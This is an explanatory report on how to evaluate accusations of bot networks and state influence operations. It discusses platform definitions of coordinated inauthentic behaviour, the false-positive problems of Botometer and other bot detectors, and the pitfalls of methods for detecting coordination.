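# Checking AI-based claims about coordinated fake accounts and state influence operations

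## What is being claimed when accounts are called a coordinated fake network?

An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert and sometimes run by a state, to shift public opinion or debate. On social media it usually involves accounts made to look as if they belong to unconnected private people. Such operations became a public concern after the 2016 US presidential election, when the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company that paid people to post under invented names, used Facebook, Twitter and other services to reach American voters. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) reports that the platforms generally had no clear policies against these operations before that election. Public accusations have since become routine. By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed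 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit three. AI companies, governments, academics and private firms make similar accusations, often based on a program that classifies accounts as suspect or genuine.

In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. X called them "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". According to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026), the company said that the 200 posted in a way that "could manipulate" a legitimate debate. The headline of Walker's Axios report, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), presents both China's involvement and its effect on public opinion as facts. Nitzberg's Fox Business report, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center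 messaging* (2026), also omits from its headline that the foreign link was only suspected.

### Five claims in one accusation

An accusation like this can contain five claims, and they need different evidence:

- Software does the posting.
- The accounts hide who runs them.
- They act together.
- A particular person, firm or state controls them.
- They changed what somebody saw, believed or did.

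Suppose 500 accounts all post against a planned dam. In the first case, software writes and publishes every post, and every profile names the environmental group behind it. These accounts are bots because software wholly or largely controls their posting, but they don't hide who runs them. Evidence of automation might include posts at fixed intervals through the night, or the platform's record of the program that submitted them.

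People use the word "bot" loosely. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) found journalists and researchers applying it to accounts that humans ran by hand. They also describe "cyborgs", accounts that mix human and automated posting, and point out that nobody has settled how much automation makes a user a cyborg. Someone who schedules posts with an ordinary publishing tool might qualify.

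Now suppose that the 500 are residents who don't know each other and write their own posts under false names because they fear the dam's builder. They conceal their identities but do not act together. To establish concealment, an accuser needs evidence that contradicts the profile, such as a stolen photograph or a login history that does not fit the stated home town. Concealment alone is weak evidence of bad intent. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Arab Spring participants who hid their identities to avoid surveillance and reprisals. Deception also does not require software. *It is not all automated and false* (2026), a study of the suppression of the #MahsaAmini movement on Persian Twitter, counts hired humans among the inauthentic accounts, and a search for bots alone would miss them.

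In a third version, the residents use their real names and agree in a chat group to post the same sentence at eight in the evening. They are coordinating, but a minister who says that a foreign government controls them is wrong. The evidence for coordination is that accounts behave more alike than independent people would, so checking it requires an estimate of how alike independent people's behaviour would be (a null model). Showing control requires different evidence, such as payments, shared infrastructure or instructions from the sponsor.

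Finally, suppose a foreign ministry runs all 500 accounts and nobody reads them. Attribution, which means identifying who is behind the accounts, would be correct, but a claim that they had an effect would be false. This happens often. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes six networks aimed at the 2022 US midterm elections, which Twitter had connected to China and Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. For the 2026 accounts, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Clemson University researcher found zero engagement for most of the bots that X had blamed. Likes are a rough measure, since people read posts without liking them and fake accounts can like one another's posts. A claim that the accounts changed opinion would also need some comparison with what people would have thought without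 them.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) draws a similar distinction, treating coordination, inauthenticity and harmfulness as independent of one another. It notes that existing methods detect coordination fairly well but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. Mannocci and colleagues describe bot scores as a common way of estimating whether coordinated users are inauthentic, which treats evidence of automation as evidence of inauthenticity. This approach would misclassify both the labelled bots and the frightened residents described above.

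### Facebook's term and the objection to it

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. Facebook (2018) introduced the phrase as an enforcement label on 31 July of that year, when it removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts without saying who was behind them. A known IRA account had been an administrator of one of the Pages for seven minutes. Alex Stamos, then the company's chief security officer, judged this and the other evidence insufficient for attribution, partly because another group could have copied the IRA's well-publicised techniques. Facebook was therefore claiming that the accounts were coordinated and hid who ran them, but not that any particular group was responsible. Stamos said that enforcing the rules did not depend on attribution.

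The definition has changed several times since. The first version, explained in a short post by Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy (Gleicher, 2018), covered groups of Pages or people working together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. The next year, *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) made the use of fake accounts central and treated campaigns by foreign actors or governments separately. Gleicher also wrote that the company acted on behaviour, regardless of who the actors were or what they said, because most of the content in such campaigns was not provably false. By the time Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, published its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), the definition included an effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal.

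Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, no longer includes that element. It requires a particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. Meta has also dropped a separate category for government interference, and "foreign interference" now depends on whether the operators are in a different country from their audience. So a network that Meta labels foreign interference today need not have any link to a state, and takedown counts from different years do not measure quite the same thing.

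Other companies used different criteria. Twitter's public archive of information operations included only accounts that the company could reliably tie to a government or state-linked actor, and Google never defined its category precisely. These differences affected which companies reported Spamouflage, a China-based propaganda campaign that ran across several platforms. François and douek found it in Google's and Twitter's disclosures but, as of 2021, not in Facebook's reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Reddit looked at similar low-quality posts about Hong Kong and saw no sign of widespread coordination and no breach of its rules.

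The best-known objection to the term is that ordinary politics is full of coordination. The legal scholar evelyn douek made this case in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020). Her main example was the teenagers and K-pop fans who reserved seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa with no intention of going. They deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan, and traded tips on getting phone numbers to sign up with false details. Many people found this funny, but douek asked how they would have felt if conspiracy theorists had done the same to a Biden rally, or if Russian youths had signed up for American protests. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), a notice of the essay, quotes her view that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree". Party volunteers raise the same difficulty.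 Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes Shannon McGregor of the University of North Carolina, who calls enlisting supporters in coordinated posting a routine campaign practice.

Facebook replied that its definition requires fake accounts, so it excluded the Tulsa stunt. It also excluded 14 large Pages that presented themselves as independent while publishing the same articles from the conservative site the Daily Wire, at the same time and with the same text. The requirement protects fans and volunteers who post as themselves, but it leaves open most of what douek wanted to know, such as how many accounts make a network and whether a false location or a hidden financial tie is enough to make an account fake. It also makes the accusation depend entirely on whether accounts are fake, which platforms are much better placed to see than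 anyone else.

The fake-account test also misses coordination through real accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which verified, real people post text that an AI system has generated centrally for them. The apparent variety of opinion is manufactured even though every account is authentic. Whether to class this with party volunteering or with bot farms is a question of values that no detector can settle.

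### What each accuser can see

Platforms have the richest technical records: IP addresses (which give a rough location), devices, login patterns and connections between accounts. These records can show that forty accounts posing as neighbours run on one phone, but they are less good at showing who is paying. DiResta, who worked on such cases at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes that technical signals might make Twitter confident that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. Operators can also disguise these signals. Those behind the 2018 Facebook Pages used virtual private networks, which mask a user's location, and paid third parties to buy their advertisements.

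AI companies started this work later, as operators began using chatbots to write posts. They hold the customer's prompts, the model's replies and the account records. An AI company can therefore read a request for forty comments in the voices of forty different voters, which a platform never sees. But once the customer has copied the comments elsewhere, the company has to search for them much as any outsider would.

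Academics, journalists and private research firms mostly work from public posts. Gorwa and Guilbeault list data that academics lack, including IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints (the settings by which a site can recognise a returning browser). Outsiders can, however, follow a campaign across platforms, while each company sees mainly its own service. The Stanford group published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024, many based on data that platforms had shared. According to DiResta, the extra evidence supported the platform's description in some cases but not others.

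Governments add intercepted communications, human sources and the legal power to compel records. Stamos conceded in 2018 that US law enforcement had much more information than Facebook did. Governments also have their own interests. François and douek recount that French officials sent Facebook evidence of Russian disinformation in Africa while people associated with the French military were running their own covert network there. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that Vietnam's government pressed Facebook to remove "false accounts" that had voiced anti-government views.

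### Counting a detector's mistakes

Many accusations start with a classifier, a program that sorts accounts into classes, usually by giving each a score. The threshold is the score above which an account counts as a bot or as coordinated. Raising it spares more genuine users and lets more of the network escape. Suppose that the 500 dam accounts are a covert network after all, that they sit among 10,000 accounts discussing the dam, and that a classifier produces these invented results:

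| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network accounts | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Genuine accounts | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of accounts in the population that belong to the network, is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Recall, the share of network accounts that the classifier flags, is 400 out of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of genuine accounts that it flags, is 190 out of 9,500, or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the network, is 400 out of 590, or about 68%.

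The classifier is right about 9,710 of the 10,000 accounts, so its maker could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy. Yet nearly a third of the accounts it flags are genuine. For a published list of names, the figure that matters is precision, the share of flagged accounts that are actually fake, and it falls as the network becomes a smaller part of the population.

All of these figures depend on knowing which row an account belongs in. Ground truth is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct when they train or test a detector. For bots, these labels have often come from people judging profiles. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that people are not particularly good at this and that researchers can never be fully certain an account is a bot. The labels also determine which claim the detector addresses. High precision on labels for automation does not show that a detector can identify coordination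 or who runs the accounts.

### When a claim is auditable

A claim is auditable if someone who does not trust whoever made it can test it with evidence available to them, and could find it false. One accusation may contain both auditable and unauditable claims. Engagement on X is publicly visible, so the Clemson researcher could test whether the data-centre accounts had an audience. Without X's login and device records, an outsider would find it much harder to test whether 200,000 accounts form a single Chinese farm. A platform's statement that a network met its internal definition is harder still to test because, as François and douek conclude, outsiders cannot know how platforms make that decision.

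An accusation that names a state can later be corrected. Twitter had linked 228 accounts to Russia, but after an independent researcher pointed out an inconsistency, the company announced in February 2019 that it had misidentified them and could more confidently associate them with Venezuela.

That was a check on a particular accusation, which is different from checking a method. To check a method, a tester runs the classifier on accounts with trusted labels and counts the errors, as in the table. The result describes its performance on accounts like those in the test, and may not carry over to another language, platform or year. To check an accusation, the tester needs the list of accounts and the evidence about them. An accusation needs its own check because a sound method will still flag some innocent people, like the 190 above, and a poor one will sometimes be right. Twitter's correction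 changed the country attached to 228 accounts, but it didn't show how often the company's attributions were wrong.

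## How often do bot detectors mistake people for bots?

Much of the public evidence on this question comes from Botometer, a tool that researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter and first called BotOrNot. It scored accounts on how closely they resembled bots, and social scientists used it more than any other detector. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) reports that it turned up in 918 Google Scholar results by July 2020. Botometer stopped collecting new data from Twitter in 2023, but many older bot counts depend on it, and researchers still train new detectors on much of the same labelled data.

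### From an account to a score

*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), written by three of Botometer's makers, describes how version 4 of the tool worked. Given a username, the program fetched the account's 200 most recent tweets and other people's tweets that mentioned it. From these and the profile, it calculated more than 1,000 numbers, called features, such as the length of the screen name, the age of the account, the timing of posts and the number of verbs in the tweets.

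Botometer was a supervised classifier, meaning that it learned from accounts people had labelled as human or bot. From those examples it built a random forest, a large set of rules that each used some of the features to classify a new account as more like the humans or the bots in the training data. The score, between 0 and 1, depended on how many rules classified the account as a bot. Version 4 used a separate forest for each type of bot and another for humans, then combined their results.

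A score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance that the account was a bot. Yang and colleagues say that users often read it that way, and from version 3 the website displayed scores from 0 to 5 to discourage this. The makers also added a "complete automation probability", which combined the score with an assumption about how common bots are. In their example, an account with a raw score of 0.96 has a probability of 90%, because 90% of accounts scoring above 0.96 are bots. They mistakenly call the other 10% a false positive rate. It is one minus the precision, which can differ greatly from the false positive rate.

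### From a score to a count

To estimate how many bots took part in a discussion, researchers had to choose the score above which an account counted as a bot, and there was no agreed threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser give two well-known cases. The Pew Research Center used 0.43 in a 2018 study, which concluded that automated accounts had posted two-thirds of the tweets linking to popular websites. Keller and Klinger used 0.76 when they estimated that bots grew from 7.1% to 9.9% of the followers of German parties during the 2017 election campaign. Botometer's FAQ advised against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot.

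The choice of threshold can reverse a finding. To demonstrate this, Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's shares. Likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets at a threshold of 0.5, but a larger share of the Apple tweets at 0.7. The result changed because many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, whereas more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

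In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) think that bot counts that depend on a threshold score are circular, because the more bots researchers expect, the lower the threshold they will pick and the more they will find. They think leaving the threshold unchanged doesn't help, because any classifier already contains an assumption about how common bots are.

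### A test on accounts of known type

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of Botometer on 4,134 accounts. They chose nearly half of these because a person could easily classify them. The humans among them were 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots were 928 mostly English-language accounts, many of them listed in a public directory of creative bots, and 27 German-language ones. The other 2,161 accounts were humans and bots that Botometer's makers had labelled and used to train it. A script requested a score for every account each day from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

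One common measure of a detector is the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. A detector no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Botometer's AUC was 0.85 on the whole collection, 0.93 when the humans were American politicians and 0.77 when they were German politicians. Its makers had reported 0.94 on their own data.

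The AUC does not reflect how rare bots are. Bots made up 40% of the test accounts, a far larger share than anyone supposed Twitter had, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their data to create a population of 100,000 with 15% bots, the share estimated by Botometer's makers. At Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people (a precision of 0.59), and the detector missed about 80% of the bots (a recall of about 0.2). When the human accounts were those of German politicians, precision fell to 0.24 and recall to about 0.1, and a flagged account was only 1.6 times as likely to be a bot as one picked at random.

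The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2% of the mostly English-language bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. The same was true of 7.4% of the German politicians but only 0.6% of the American ones. A study that collected its scores on a single day would be hard to replicate, even with the same accounts and threshold.

Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians might have been using automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser manually checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found one possible case, a woman who had linked her Facebook account so that her posts there also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had been largely inactive.

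These are particular kinds of accounts, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge. Politicians are not typical users, and these bots openly identify themselves as bots. Covert bots are presumably harder to detect, so recall for them may be below 0.2.

### Why rare bots make a flag unreliable

The 15% was an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it. Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Among *N* accounts there are *bN* bots, and the detector flags *r* × *bN* of them. There are (1 − *b*)*N* genuine accounts, and it flags *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the first group of flagged accounts divided by both groups together:

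precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's figures imply a false positive rate, *f*, of about 2.5%. Their population of 100,000 accounts had 15,000 bots, of which the detector flagged about 3,000. If those 3,000 were 59% of all flagged accounts, the detector also flagged about 2,080 of the 85,000 people.

That sounds low. But suppose that recall and the false positive rate stay the same while bots become rarer:

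| Base rate | Bots flagged per 100,000 accounts | People flagged per 100,000 accounts | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10,000 | 1,230 | 89% |
| 15% | 3,000 | 2,080 | 59% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2,330 | 30% |
| 1% | 200 | 2,430 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in every row. The number of bots it could find changes from row to row, but the number of people it flags by mistake hardly does. To reach 90% precision at a 1% base rate with the same recall, it could mistakenly flag no more than about one genuine account in 4,500.

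A quicker way to do this calculation is to divide recall by the false positive rate. Here that gives about 8, so a flag multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by about 8. At a 1% base rate, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 8 to 99, so a flagged account is still much more likely to be a person. For the German politicians, the implied false positive rate was about 5.6% and the multiplier was less than 2.

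By the same arithmetic, a study can estimate the share of bots correctly even when most of the accounts it flags belong to people. If 3% of accounts are bots, this detector flags about 600 bots and 2,380 people in every 100,000 accounts. A study would then correctly report 3% bots, although four in five of the flagged accounts belong to people. If there were no bots, it would report 2.5%.

A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct the count. The true share of bots is (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), where *f* is the share of people wrongly flagged and *r* is the share of bots correctly flagged. Gallwitz and Kreil's charge of circularity is therefore a little too strong, since this method estimates how common bots are without assuming the answer. But the error rates must be measured on the kind of accounts under study, which requires hand-labelling accounts from the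 same discussion. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser complain that many studies using Botometer did no such validation.

### Who the flagged accounts belonged to

In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil repeated Keller and Klinger's analysis of the German parties' followers, using the same threshold of 0.76. It flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts (51.8%) as bots, which would mean that the share of bots had grown fivefold since the election. They then sorted the flagged accounts by score and examined every 2,500th by hand, 109 in total.

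Gallwitz and Kreil found no social bots, which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion, among the accounts they examined. More than 20 of the accounts had posted only one tweet, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum. Many others had been dormant for months or years. Six had sent at least one tweet through a mobile game, and a local branch of the conservative CDU party often cross-posted from Facebook and Instagram.

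Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots following the parties was zero. Their sample of 109 accounts can't quite support that. Even with no social bots in the sample, up to about 2.7% of the 270,572 flagged accounts (some 7,300) could have been social bots at the usual 95% confidence level, and the two researchers did not check accounts below the threshold.

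Gallwitz and Kreil took their second sample from a study of vaccine information by Dunn and colleagues, who shared their list of bots. At a threshold of 0.5, Botometer had flagged 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts that had tweeted on the subject. This was a fairer test because it included only accounts that had tweeted about vaccines, which excluded most dormant ones. Of 132 sampled accounts, 11 no longer existed. Gallwitz and Kreil judged that people ran 116 of the remaining 121, with no sign of automation. These people included a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were in the study because they had retweeted an appeal for a canine blood donor that contained the word "vaccinations".

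The other five used some automation, such as to post job advertisements, but none of them spread vaccine-critical material. Precision was therefore about 4%, even when harmless automation is counted as a correct detection. If all 11 deleted accounts had been bots, precision would have been 12%. Dunn and colleagues had concluded that bots played only a limited part in spreading such material, so these errors did not lead to an alarming headline.

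Gallwitz and Kreil describe two other teams that checked Botometer's output by hand and got similar results. L. He and colleagues reviewed 500 accounts from the debate about masks and found no bots, but Botometer had flagged 29 of them, a false positive rate of 5.8%. In a study of opinions on vaccines, Poddar and colleagues checked 68 flagged accounts and found that one was automated.

Botometer also missed many real bots. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil found that it classified 60.7% of the bots in the Botwiki directory as human.

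### Benchmarks that one question can solve

Botometer's makers reported an AUC of 0.99 for version 4, which is hard to reconcile with results like these. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Researchers usually test detectors on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled accounts, and a detector can do well on a benchmark by learning how it was assembled.

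The team found this by accident. In *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*, Schutzman told Walsh that they had only wanted to remove bots from a study of harmful information. When an off-the-shelf model classified the first dataset with 99% accuracy, "we assumed we'd done something wrong," he said.

They then tried to classify the accounts in 11 benchmarks using decision trees with at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. On a widely used collection from 2017, one question was enough for 98% accuracy, two percentage points below the best published neural network. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The accounts labelled human came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so people who had written about earthquakes were over-represented. On a 2020 benchmark, asking whether Twitter had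 verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best model. Its creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

If this only meant that bots are easy to spot, a detector trained on one benchmark should also work on another, but usually it doesn't. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on each dataset and tested them on the others, measuring balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that a detector gets right. Most scores were close to 0.5, which is what guessing would get. Training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out helped little, with six of ten scores between 0.52 and 0.57. The best results came mainly where datasets shared accounts or the same research group had collected them.

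When a bot detector's makers add critics' examples to its training data, those accounts can no longer be used to test how well it handles unfamiliar ones. In April 2018 Botometer classed 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots at a threshold of 0.5. By May 2019 the share had dropped to 0.4%, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the makers had added those accounts to the training data as humans. The training data for version 4 did include politicians and bots from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study, which probably made the tool better.

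### The COVID-19 count

In May 2020, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University announced that nearly half of the Twitter accounts discussing the coronavirus were probably bots. The claim spread widely. Kazemi (2020), an independent researcher who studies bots, called the study bad in a Twitter thread and noted that the same laboratory's earlier work had counted an account as a bot once the likelihood reached 60%.

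He contrasted it with a paper on the same subject by Emilio Ferrara, one of the makers of Botometer. Ferrara had published his search terms, his method and the identifiers of the tweets, and had compared only the accounts with the highest and lowest scores. Kazemi used this material to check the paper and was finding mistakes within two days. The upper cut-off was the 90th percentile of scores, which was only 0.44. Such a cut-off puts a tenth of the accounts in the bot group even if people run all of them. Kazemi also looked at accounts scoring above 0.9, and every one he had seen by then appeared to belong to a real person, typically someone older who cross-posted from Facebook.

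He then audited the labels in one of Botometer's training sets. He found that student labellers had marked a city councilwoman and people writing in creole as bots. About 5% of the "bots" he had checked were players of a single mobile game that posted their progress automatically. That percentage is rough because it comes from a thread he wrote as he worked, which covered about a third of the set.

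A bare figure of "nearly half" is weak evidence about the accounts discussing COVID-19, since Botometer had once classified nearly half of Congress as bots. We can't tell from this how many of the COVID-19 accounts were bots. Kazemi still called Ferrara's paper good science because he could check it.

### What the defenders say

Yang and colleagues accept that Botometer makes mistakes, particularly with inactive accounts, languages other than English and new kinds of bot. CNetS's announcement, *Botometer V4*, says version 4 generalised better to unseen accounts than the previous model, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree that it performed better overall. Yang and colleagues object to critics who pick a small set of accounts with many false positives and conclude that no detector works. They recommend choosing a threshold by hand-labelling accounts from the discussion under study or, failing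 that, repeating the analysis at several thresholds. They also say people should not use a score to dismiss an opponent as a bot.

Where possible, they prefer that researchers compare the whole distribution of scores between groups instead of counting bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already considered this and advised against it, because groups with the same proportion of bots could have quite different score distributions. The German and American politicians in their study would appear to differ in "bottiness" even though all of them were human.

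Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) replied more fully in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, which they revised for journal publication in 2025. They are not neutral, since Yang and Menczer worked on Botometer and Cresci helped create several of the datasets that Hays and colleagues criticised. Their main objection is that Gallwitz and Kreil used a different definition of a bot. Botometer was meant to detect any account with some automation, but Gallwitz and Kreil counted accounts as human even if they posted news headlines or cross-posted through apps. Cresci and colleagues also say it is unreasonable to condemn a whole field after testing one detector.

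The point about definitions is fair and probably explains some of the errors among the party followers, but it can't explain most of the errors overall. In the vaccine sample, 116 of 121 accounts showed no automation of any kind, and neither did 26 of the 27 politicians.

In their reply to Hays and colleagues, Cresci and colleagues argue that a rule fitted to one dataset should not be compared with a detector meant for general use. They add that benchmarks will always have quirks, because bots come in groups that one operator creates for one purpose, and nobody can draw a random sample of bots that are trying to stay hidden. Both arguments seem partly right, though Hays and colleagues had said explicitly that they were not proposing their simple rules as bot detectors. And if a representative benchmark is impossible, high scores on the existing ones are even weaker evidence of how well detectors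 work in real use. Cresci and colleagues more or less accept this, describing performance on known data as merely a proxy for performance in the wild, and bot detection as "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

The best argument from defenders of this research is that it has sometimes worked. Platforms have removed malicious accounts that academics identified, and in other cases later removals matched what researchers had reported. These cases are good evidence that some detectors find some real bots, but they don't give a false positive rate because they leave out the people whom the same methods wrongly flagged.

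The two sides end up recommending similar practices. Cresci and colleagues' checklist includes testing several thresholds, checking a sample of the results by hand and sharing the accounts along with their scores. Gallwitz and Kreil go further and would ignore any claim about how common social bots are if it comes without a list of accounts.

### After Botometer

Botometer depended on fetching an account's latest tweets, so it could not continue as before when Twitter ended free data access for researchers in 2023. Its successor, Botometer X, returns archived scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to the developers' June 2024 notice on the page for OSoMe's *botometer* software. Users can also calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* page. An archived score does not reflect anything an account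 has done since mid-2023.

Newer detectors have much the same problems. Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Social Bots*, report that detectors often classify the same account differently and give no measure of uncertainty. Meng, Wang and Peng, in *Navigating Ambiguities*, reviewed communication research and found that researchers frequently chose detection methods poorly suited to what they were studying. Bots have also become harder to recognise because operators can use language models to write their posts.

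*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that relies on changes in an account's behaviour. It encodes the account's actions as a string of symbols, cuts the string into segments and measures how much the segments differ. Genuine users tended to change moderately, while bots were often either very repetitive or very erratic. The detector had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.86, compared with 0.93 and 0.91 for Botometer's version 4.

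The published figures do not include a false positive rate, but one can be estimated from them. The test included 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans, so 43% of the accounts were bots. If the published figures describe performance on the bots, the new detector wrongly flagged about 10% of the humans and Botometer about 5%. If 5% of accounts were bots, about 30% of the accounts the new detector flagged would be bots, compared with 48% for Botometer. If 1% were bots, those shares would be 8% and 15%.

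The detector would probably do worse in real use. The labels come from datasets dated 2017 to 2020, several of which Hays and colleagues had criticised. Ariyarathne and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of the same collection, so the detector never faced an unfamiliar source of accounts. They also left out every account with fewer than 20 tweets, which is reasonable for a method that analyses past behaviour, but this removes the near-silent accounts that Botometer often mistook for bots.

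## When is similar behaviour evidence of coordination?

Bot detectors score one account at a time, so they can miss a network whose operators write their own posts and keep each account looking ordinary. Researchers who look for coordination compare accounts with each other. They assume that people acting independently rarely share the same ten links or repost the same twenty messages, so accounts that do may be working together. But people who follow the same news and post often also resemble one another, sometimes closely, without coordinating.

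### From shared posts to suspicious groups

Most studies follow roughly the same four steps. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, used them on 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from October to December 2023:

1. Record what each account shared. The team counted the accounts that each user reposted and the hashtags, links, words and images in each user's own posts.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 0 for two accounts with nothing in common and 1 for two that used the same items in the same proportions. Rare items count for more than popular ones.
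3. Keep the strongest links. The team kept the top 0.001%.
4. Extract the groups that remain connected, in this case those with at least six accounts.

This left 11 groups of accounts, 541 accounts in total. In one group, every account had posted the same sentence urging American lawmakers to press for de-escalation. The sentence came from a public campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation. The method had correctly found accounts using the same text, but supporters copying a lobby's suggested wording would produce the same pattern. Elmas and colleagues suggest that reposting bots may have been involved, because the accounts wrote almost nothing else and reposted heavily, though they say this needs confirmation. Heavy reposting is weak evidence here, since reposts made up 88% of all tweets collected.

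Only three of the 11 groups widely spread misleading claims. Most of the others posted advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals.

### Choices that change the groups

An analyst has to decide which actions to compare. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 detection methods on 26 operations that Twitter had attributed to state actors. Methods that examined a single type of action worked only if the operation relied on that action. Counting shared reposts, for example, failed on the Iranian operations. Investigators of a new network usually don't know in advance which type of action will reveal coordination.

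Analysts who compare accounts on several types of action must decide how to combine them. Elmas and colleagues linked two accounts if they were similar enough in any one type. A stricter rule would require similarity in every type and leave only the most tightly coordinated accounts. In *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025), Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues compared such options on two Twitter datasets and found that merging all the actions into one network could lose groups that were visible when the types were kept separate.

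Many methods also require the matching actions to happen close together in time. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, linked accounts that reposted the same post within a set time window, and tested windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 labelled operations. In one Chinese dataset, the average number of groups per window rose from about three to 576 as the window lengthened. Short windows tended to produce groups made up almost entirely of operation accounts, but for the Armenian operation and one of the Venezuelan ones they hardly ever produced such a group. The precision figures leave out windows that had no group with a majority of operation accounts, so they overstate how reliable short windows would be in practice. Longer windows caught slower operations but also linked more ordinary users who had reposted the same popular content.

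Letting consecutive windows overlap made little difference. The team also found that the strength of the links inside a group was a poor indicator of whether its members belonged to an operation. In the Egyptian and Emirati data, the largest group found with a one-minute window consisted almost entirely of operation accounts, but its members seldom had more than one repost in common within a window.

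The threshold for a strong link also matters. If an analyst keeps a fixed share of links, such as the top 0.001%, some will remain even if every account acted independently. The 90th-percentile cut-off for bot scores in the COVID-19 paper that Kazemi checked has the same problem. A fixed minimum similarity score avoids it but tends to select very active accounts, as the Cuban example below illustrates.

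### Groups among independent accounts

Programs that divide networks into groups generally return groups even when none exist. *Community detection in networks* (2016), a guide to these programs, says that many find groups in random networks, and that most can't test whether a result is more than chance. *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* says that all clustering procedures find clusters in random data.

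Modularity is a popular way to score a division of a network into groups. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share expected if the links were random. If someone fixes the groups in advance, a random network should score about zero. But the program searches a huge number of divisions for the highest score, which can be well above zero even in a random network. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* therefore recommends always comparing a network's modularity with that of a random network.

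Coincidences are hard to avoid when comparing many pairs of accounts. A set of 10,000 accounts contains almost 50 million pairs, so a resemblance that arises by chance in one pair in 100,000 will appear in about 500 of them. A strict similarity cut-off will keep those pairs.

### Two pairs with the same similarity

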